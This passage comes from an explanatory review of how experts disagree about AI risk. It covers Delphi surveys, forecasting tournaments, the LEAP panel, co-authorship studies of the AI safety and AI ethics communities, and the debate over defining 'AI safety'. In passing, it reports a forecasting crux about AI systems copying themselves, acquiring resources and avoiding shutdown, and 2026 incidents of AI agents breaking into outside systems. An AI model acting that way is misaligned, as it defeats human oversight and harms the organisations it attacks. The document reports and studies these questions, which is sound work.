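| 1 (not at all vulnerable) | 0 | 0 |
| Within one point of the median, 4 | 95% | 95% |
| Exactly on the median | 70% | 55% |
| Consensus? | Yes | No |

The ratings for schools fail only because too few experts chose 4. They would pass the version of the rule in the paper's supplement, which requires more than 50% on the median. They would also pass the version in the chart captions, which include only the 90% condition. Some results that the charts mark as consensus may therefore fail the stricter rule.

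Experts agreed most at the top of the scale. When the median rating for a group's vulnerability was 5, 81% of the results counted as consensus, compared with 14% when it was 3. This is partly arithmetic, because a median of 5 requires at least half the experts to choose 5, while a median of 3 can occur when experts are split between high and low ratings.

Saeri and colleagues did not apply such a rule to severity, because each expert gave a spread of probabilities rather than a single rating. The finding about the 18 risks is therefore an average, and it would be a mistake to report it as a consensus. Saeri and colleagues blur this a little in their conclusion, where they write, shortly after giving the severity results, that "expert consensus" points to ways forward.

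### Disagreement about facts and about responsibility

The panel generally rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable groups. It assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreements about vulnerability as largely factual and those about responsibility as largely about values.

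One panellist, for example, rated the property business as much more vulnerable to false information than the others did, because it handles a lot of money, involves many small firms and already suffers from fraud. Records of losses in different industries could show who was right. Disagreement about the chance of catastrophe is also about facts, but there are few past cases to learn from, and even if a risk does no great damage by 2030, that will not show that a 10% estimate was too high.

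The argument over who should prevent discrimination by AI is different because more data would not settle it. One expert held users more responsible than developers and compared AI to knives, saying that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another expert, writing about responsibility more generally, compared developers to social media companies, which are better placed to stop false information than the individuals who share it. These two experts could agree on every fact about how AI causes harm and still disagree about who should act.

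Some of the disagreement may have been only about words. The survey used a single rating of responsibility to cover whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and whether it helps cause the harm. One expert rated governments and regulators "minimally responsible" for dealing with fraud, reasoning that a judge is not responsible for the crimes that come before the court. But the same expert thought governments and regulators should require others to act, which is probably what many of those who gave them a high rating had in mind. A Delphi study should be good at clearing up misunderstandings like this, but separate questions would have done so more reliably.

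Experts on AI risk have a stronger claim to be heard on how systems fail and who can fix them than on who should bear the cost. In its public summary of the study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team writes that "experts point to three implications": stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Some panellists did call for regulation in their comments, but the survey did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so these conclusions are mainly the team's own. The panel included nine people from frontier AI companies and two from Africa, and a panel with more of either might have divided the responsibility differently.

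## Forecasting studies and attempts to settle expert disagreement

A forecasting study collects probabilities for events that people can later check. Each question names an outcome, a date and a rule for deciding whether the outcome happened, and organisers often reward accurate answers. The Delphi experts also gave probabilities, but these would be hard to score in 2030 because the definition of a catastrophe included harms such as a global collapse of democracy, and people could argue for years about whether that had happened.

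Many of these studies recruit "superforecasters", people whose past predictions were unusually accurate. The idea comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He later ran tournaments in which volunteers predicted world events, and found that a small share of them, often with no special knowledge of the subject, stayed more accurate than the rest.

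A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, while someone who gives it 20% scores 0.64. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance gets the best expected score by saying 70% rather than exaggerating.

Scoring forecasts by their squared error works badly for very unlikely events. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and another puts it at 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens, they score 0.00000001 and 0.00001225, both nearly perfect. It would take hundreds of similar forecasts to tell which of them was better calibrated. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because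 feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, tried to avoid these problems with a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants wrote down their reasons, debated them for months and earned rewards for persuading others.

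For events too distant to check, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives participants a reason to think carefully, but it could also tempt them to report what they expect others to say rather than what they believe.

The table gives the median final forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
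|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about six times theirs for 2100. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous, though a sixfold difference is still large.

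Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views in four months. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less puzzling if participants had looked for support for what they already believed, knowing that events would not soon prove them wrong. They support the second explanation by noting that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

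That evidence is not conclusive, because somebody who sincerely believes that the danger will arrive with much more capable AI would also give low short-run forecasts and high long-run ones. Superforecasters, for their part, usually start from how often similar events have happened, which works well for elections and wars but gives little guidance on a technology with no precedent.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

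The institute next tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The team counted extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as existential catastrophes, but excluded a lasting dystopia because they struggled to write a rule for recognising one. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

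The participants searched for cruxes, which are smaller questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about the larger one. The answers also had to be available by 2030. One candidate was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

A simple way to value a crux is to work out how far a person expects the answer to move their forecast:

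value = P(yes) × |forecast if yes − forecast now| + P(no) × |forecast if no − forecast now|

Here is an invented example with one person from each side:

| | Concerned | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 26% | 5.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 16% | 0.5% |

For the concerned person, the value is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4, or 4.8 percentage points. For the sceptic, it is 0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.9 points. A question can also have no value, even if it is about an important event. In notes published with the study's data, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who sees a 15% chance of a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and such an attack would not change her estimate.

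Resolving a valuable crux can widen a disagreement. In the invented example, the two people start 19 points apart. A "no" would reduce the gap to 15.5 points, but a "yes" would widen it to 20.5, because both would become more worried and the concerned person would move further. The expected gap is 17.5 points using the concerned person's 40% chance of a "yes", and 16 using the sceptic's 10%.

The expected gap shrinks only because the two people disagree about how likely the answer is to be "yes". Consistent forecasters never expect new evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction, because if they did, they should already have changed it. If both gave "yes" the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 19 points.

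In the real study, one of the best cruxes, the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Evidence that would sway one side often wouldn't sway the other. The questions most valuable to the concerned participants tended to be about alignment, while those most valuable to the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

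Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed, because participants put in many hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the team asked about the next thousand years and included other severe outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics were therefore far from confident that AI would turn out well, and mainly doubted that it would wipe people out this century.

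### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Both of those studies predate most of today's AI systems. A newer project by the institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public. Across all the early questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

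The institute misreported one of its survey results, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

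The ninth wave of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates of the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

The superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic than the experts about harm on this scale. In 2022, a different group of superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. Forecasters most often expected a major harm event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires an AI system to attempt a takeover.

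The panel also gave the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the experts' median answers, with and without an assumption about AI progress up to 2030:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" means AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Rapid progress raises the risk fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and about twelvefold for 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But some expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. A person can therefore reasonably give a high probability to the 50-death event and a very low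 one to the global catastrophe.

Wave 9 also shows that a forecast's outcome can depend on the exact wording of the question. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and the company had already released both models.

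### Forecasters who underestimated progress

The panel's figures for catastrophe depend on how fast AI improves, which its members have tended to underestimate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it less. Todd, a panel member, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

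In the panel's early surveys, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the experts were right to think it likely, but few of them probably expected it within a year.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the wave before the one about risk, reports that both groups had already raised their expectations since the summer of 2025 of how much AI would affect society by 2040. If the rapid scenario now looks more likely than it did in May 2026, the experts' answers imply that the risk is higher too. Someone who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to about 1% for 2030 and from 2% to 5% for 2050.

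However, people who are wrong about the speed of progress may still be right about the danger. In the adversarial collaboration, near-term progress on many AI abilities turned out to be a weak crux. LEAP's rapid scenario matters more, probably because it describes AI that outperforms people at almost everything, a much bigger change than a higher score on a mathematics test.

### Forecasts after the summer of 2026

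No published panel result shows whether forecasters became more worried after the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Wave 9 closed on 10 June. Wave 10, which closed on 7 July, covered AI's benefits and did not repeat the catastrophe question. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in Wave 10 expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow.

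Later forecasts come from AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard that takes the median answer of four leading language models. On 10 September, the median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. LEAP's experts had given 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

This difference cannot be attributed to the incidents because the forecasters were different, the questions were only similar, and the dashboard launched too late to provide a comparable figure from before the summer. The models' answers also varied, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

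The models deserve some attention as forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance. But those questions had answers within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes how well this success carries over to less conventional questions, such as what will happen if another event happens first, as an open problem. A forecast for 2100 is even less conventional, and the models may partly be repeating published human estimates.

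Asking the same panel the Wave 9 questions again would provide the best evidence. It would be just as interesting to question the sceptics from the adversarial collaboration again, since they said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theoretical arguments.

### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

The experts in the Delphi study gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030. The LEAP experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance, while the experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35% and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. The Delphi estimate is about 60 times the highest of these and over 2,000 times the lowest.

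Most of this gap probably comes from the definitions. A tenth of the world's population is over 800 million people, whereas the Delphi threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on a similar scale. We can estimate how much this matters because the same panel in Wave 9 also considered the much smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, and the same calculation for superforecasters gives about 18%.

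| Who | Outcome | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2030 | 0.01% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2030 | 0.35% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | about 16% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | September 2030 | 21.5% |

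Changing the threshold therefore raised the same experts' answer about fiftyfold, to 16%, which is close to the Delphi figure. The calculation is rough, since it multiplies medians and the deadlines differ slightly. More importantly, 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. A failure in a hospital's computer system could kill 50 people and cost far less than $100 billion, so 16% is probably well above the probability LEAP's experts would give for the Delphi study's thresholds for deaths and money.

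*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* collected forecasts from 46 experts on the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match expert virologists on certain laboratory problems. At 1.5% a year, the chance over five years would be about 7%. The Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of catastrophe, but that figure covers both AI weapons and cyberattacks, and $100 billion in losses is much easier to imagine than such a deadly epidemic.

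In other ways, the Delphi definition was broader than LEAP's. LEAP asked about a single event, whereas some Delphi panellists counted losses that build up year after year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow. Five years of losses at that level would total $125 billion. If AI were responsible for most of that, ordinary fraud would pass the Delphi threshold without any one disaster causing it.

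The Delphi definition also covered political harm, which death counts leave out. If AI progress is rapid, the median LEAP expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Someone who agreed could rate the risk of catastrophe from power centralisation quite high and still think mass death from AI is very unlikely.

The remaining difference may come from how the researchers collected and summarised the answers. Saeri and colleagues published averages, while the forecasting studies report medians. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average probability of extinction was about three times the median. If the same ratio held for the Delphi answers, the median for dangerous capabilities would be around 7%, lower than LEAP's 16% for the smaller event. The Delphi study's points scale and its choice of specialists in AI risk may also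 have raised its figures.

No study has put the same question to both groups, so nobody can say how much each of these contributed. The 2022 tournament did give experts and superforecasters the same question, definition, deadline and rewards. Their answers for 2030 still differed by a factor of 35, and that disagreement is about AI itself.

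## Studies of research papers and the argument over a narrow or broad definition

Experts who disagree about AI often belong to research communities that publish in different places. People who study how advanced AI might fail catastrophically usually call their subject AI safety, while people who study discrimination, surveillance and other harms that AI already causes usually call theirs AI ethics. Several teams have reviewed large numbers of papers to find out what each community works on and how often the two collaborate. Each team first had to decide what counted as a safety paper, and that decision shaped much of what it found.

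### Searching for safety papers

To test the common assumption that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. The search, which ended on 1 November 2023, produced 2,783 candidates, of which they kept 383.

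Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example when an image classifier fails because some training examples are mislabelled. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, including the few papers that discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering work of making aircraft and power stations reliable, and that the field should welcome people whatever their reasons for wanting safe AI.

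That conclusion depends heavily on the word "robust". Statisticians have long used it for methods that work even with bad data, and some researchers who write about noisy labels may never have considered their work safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, but this was a matter of judgement. The search also had no term for fairness, so the variety it found is mostly technical. A hypothetical paper called "Fairer loan decisions" would have turned up only if its abstract or keywords included one of the three search words.

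The search also missed a lot of work on existential risk because it left out most preprints and all discussion on web forums such as LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities. A low count of journal papers is therefore poor evidence of how many people work on the subject.

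In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) report a qualitative study of four activities in AI safety: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. These groups were interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters enormously).

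Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path into the community. A computer science student joins a reading group, starts following the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. Money helped the community grow. In 2022 it received large grants from a fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived.

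Both studies could be accurate, even though they seem to describe different fields. Most papers on making AI reliable may come from engineers with no particular interest in human extinction, while the people who call themselves AI safety researchers, and whom politicians consult as such, may come largely from one community.

### How a co-authorship network shows separation

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured the distance between safety and ethics researchers by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers about other topics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of these papers contained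 only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

A co-authorship network is a map with a dot for each author and a line between any two who have written a paper together. If safety and ethics researchers rarely collaborate, most lines will join two people from the same community. The map also shows how many steps separate people who have never worked together. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. To see whether a pattern could be due to chance, researchers repeatedly shuffle the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the dots while leaving the lines in place, measuring again each time.

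Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, either safety or ethics. Their percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, about 50% of collaborations would be within one group.

However, the 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller found that 51% of these authors had worked on both subjects, but the calculation puts each author in one of two groups. Someone with only safety papers cannot have co-written a paper with someone who has only ethics papers, so the collaborations across the divide must involve authors who had worked on both and were assigned to one group.

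The labels also create some of the separation they are used to measure. Suppose two people write two safety papers together and nothing else. Both are labeled safety researchers because of those papers, and their collaboration counts as evidence that safety researchers tend to work with each other. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because the shuffled labels no longer depend on the papers.

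The number of steps between people shows a much milder separation:

| Pair of authors | Share connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, with shuffled labels | 21.5% |

Safety and ethics researchers were further apart than chance would predict. But ethics researchers were less likely to have a short connection to one another than to a safety researcher. The share of pairs connected within seven steps differed by only one percentage point between mixed pairs and the average for pairs from the same community, which could be due to chance.

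Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the communities are fragile. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between them. With shuffled community labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this fragility comes from the whole network's reliance on a few prolific people, and little of it is specific to safety and ethics.

### What the two communities have in common

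Researchers who never write papers together may still study the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were all those published at the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The safety papers were the 383 from the earlier review plus 1,397 that they collected mainly from safety laboratories and individual researchers. One of them then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper to up to three categories.

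Each side studied some subjects that the other hardly studied at all. Ethics researchers looked at how people can appeal against an automated decision and what happens when software manages workers, while safety researchers looked at AI systems that improve themselves and AI agents that collude. Ethics researchers also often involved the people affected by a system in their work, which safety researchers almost never did.

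The ethics and safety communities both worked on misleading benchmarks, weak regulation, malicious use and the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its answers, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want the decisions of a bank's model to be explainable so that an applicant who is refused a loan can challenge the refusal. A safety researcher is more likely to examine a model's internal workings to prevent a failure.

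Abstracts from the two communities have also grown more alike, mostly because safety abstracts have moved closer to ethics ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. The convergence could also reflect a change in sources, because the earlier review stopped in 2023 and every later safety paper came from the new collection.

### The 1,725 risks in the MIT repository

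The Delphi study's 24 risks came from a catalogue that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They searched academic databases and asked experts for published lists of AI risks, then copied every risk into the catalogue. An early version held 777 risks from 43 lists, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). The March 2026 version holds 1,725 from 74.

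The total of 1,725 is larger than the number of different dangers, because a danger that appears on ten lists counts ten times, and a list with both a privacy heading and an entry under it for leaked personal data adds two. The total therefore depends on how many lists the team has found and how finely their authors divided them.

Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into 24 groups. They started from a 2022 classification of risks from language models and added groups for risks that did not fit, including most failures of AI systems themselves. One person put each risk in the single group that fitted best, discussing it with the team when necessary. About 13% of the risks went into no group because the description was too vague or did not really describe a risk.

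Putting each risk in one group hides how risks overlap. For example, a medical chatbot that gives worse advice to an ethnic minority could go under unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups, or false information. Whichever the coder chose, the other two groups would look smaller than they are. Slattery and colleagues also attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and classed the rest as neither or unclear, but they acknowledge that many risks arise from people and AI together.

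The repository does not estimate how likely or severe any risk is, so the size of a group does not show how important it is. Only 3% of the lists mentioned the welfare of AI systems, for example, but that does not mean the risk is minor. The average list covered just 8 of the 24 groups, so a company that checks its product against a single published list will probably overlook most of the kinds of risk that other people have identified.

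### What counts of papers cannot show

Researchers who count papers in a field first set its boundary by choosing search terms. Roytburg and Miller treated "explainability" as a safety term and "deepfakes" as an ethics term, so a paper about explaining loan decisions to applicants could count as pure safety, while one about criminals using fake videos could count as pure ethics. These choices are defensible, but someone who moved a few words from one list to the other would find a different divide. A count of papers therefore cannot settle what AI safety ought to include, because researchers have to decide that when they choose the search terms.

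The studies also cover mostly English-language work. Slattery and colleagues excluded everything not in English, and the other studies relied on English search terms, English-language conferences or databases that mostly index English journals, so work published only in Chinese, for instance, is largely missing. The repository also left out documents about a single kind of risk, such as unfair decision-making, which probably removed a lot of work on AI ethics.

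Counting papers also gives a minor improvement to an image classifier the same weight as a discovery that changes how companies train their models. None of these studies measured funding or staff, which matter more than the number of papers in judging whether one community is crowding out the other.

### The case for a narrow term

Slattery and colleagues point out that people often use one word for different problems. "Privacy" can mean that a chatbot does not leak its training data or that a government does not spy on its citizens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI-caused extinction for many years, makes the same complaint about "safety". In an interview for Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), he asked for separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to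 think about different problems differently".

Albergotti agrees and points to the American agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects it to also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He adds that the people best qualified to stop terrorists from making bioweapons are unlikely to be the best judges of which ethnicities an image generator should show. Bengio and colleagues similarly left bias to other reviews in their 2026 edition.

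The argument for a narrow definition is also political, because bias is a partisan subject in the United States and bioweapons are not. Work on bioweapons could lose some support if both come under one heading. The British government dropped bias from its institute's remit a year after Albergotti's article. Supporters of a narrow term could cite that decision as evidence that the broad one was politically vulnerable, while their opponents could answer that narrowing the term is what pushes out work on bias.

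The most serious worry about a broad definition is that work on the worst outcomes will lose out if it has to compete with everything else called safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that in a broad field, work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevented more harm than other work, it would still come first, though they suspect it would not.

This is fair in principle, but it assumes that funders can compare the two. They can count unfairly refused loans, but they have only estimates of the risk of human extinction, on which superforecasters and AI experts disagree widely. Because a broad definition leaves the priorities open, a funder who trusted the higher estimates might put preventing extinction far ahead of almost anything else, while one who wanted measurable results might never fund it.

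Yudkowsky also suspects that some researchers who study bias want to broaden the term "AI safety" to stop work on preventing human extinction. He says explicitly that this is a guess about their motives, and many of the arguments for a broad term would be just as strong or weak if he were right.

### The case for a broad term

Supporters of a broad definition start from harms that people already suffer. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, gave around the time of the 2023 summit in Britain. Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked whether that was not existential for her. Roytburg and Miller describe a related "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely disasters takes money and talent away from present injustice. This argument and its reverse, the dilution worry,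 both assume that the two kinds of work compete for the same limited money and talent, but neither is backed by figures.

Yudkowsky would presumably agree that the woman in Harris's example needs help. The disagreement is about whether the same field should provide it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it should, because the methods overlap. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both, and filtering that text may help with either. The 2026 comparison by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh supports them up to a point, since both communities test models by attacking them and try to remove harmful or private data from what models have learned. But fields can share methods without sharing a name, as physics and economics do with calculus.

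The argument about control is stronger. Most technical safety research uses existing models, whatever its ultimate purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two papers that report much the same experiments, but only one explains how the results might apply to more powerful future systems. Under a narrow definition, only that paper counts as AI safety, and its authors probably already believed in catastrophic risk. Funders would then choose whom to support, and governments whom to consult, based on the definition, without anyone comparing the quality of the work.

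Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that companies will talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. A company could exploit a broad definition just as easily, by citing its chatbot's polite language as proof of safety while doing little about weapons. Safety engineers also object to how AI companies treat safety. Their profession defines it as freedom from intolerable risk, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies of replacing that decision with tests of what their models can do.

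Each side also claims that its definition came first. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that work on AI safety had always used a broad definition until the British institute tried to narrow it. Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group worried about catastrophe used the term, and that people who studied bias thought they worked in a different field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad definition, but they too say that the definition centred on catastrophe is as old as the phrase. Nelson's claim is better supported as a description of the work being done than of how people used the term.

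Even a broad definition would not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's focus on harm leaves out questions such as who has the right to make decisions by algorithm. If a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may want an explanation and an appeal, and neither is mainly meant to prevent future harm. Ethics researchers could reasonably worry that these concerns would get less attention if their field became a branch of safety.

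The vagueness of the term can be useful. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", something different groups can work on together without agreeing exactly what it is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights, jobs and biological weapons under the same term. But the agreement can break down when somebody has to write a rule. The White House blueprint treated discrimination as a safety problem. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses, so an AI model could satisfy either one and fail the other.

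Opinion about AI safety is also hard to measure because the term is loosely defined. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in a similar 2016 survey. The later survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and the paper notes that different definitions may explain the rise.

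## How international scientific reports on AI reach agreement

Governments that want one reliable account of a disputed science usually take as their model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that has reviewed climate research since 1988. In February 2024, the UK government announced the guiding principles of the International AI Safety Report and said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. However, governments can only comment on the AI report, whereas they approve every line of an IPCC summary.

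### Drafts, reviews and approval at the IPCC

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, who volunteer to read the research on a subject and write chapters about it. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second.

The full reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) run to thousands of pages, so each comes with a Summary for Policymakers. Government delegates review this summary line by line, and a sentence normally passes only when no delegation still objects to it. Scientists who wrote the chapters also attend and can resist wording that contradicts their chapters. A government that still disagrees may ask the IPCC to record its view.

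Consensus at the IPCC therefore means accepting a common text. This gives the summary unusual political weight, because a government can't easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegates approved. The process is also slow. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI conference borrow parts of the method, counts six full assessments in 37 years. That is about one every six years, and an AI assessment from six years ago would predate ChatGPT.

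### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors also have to state how sure they are, in words that mean the same thing in every chapter. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how.

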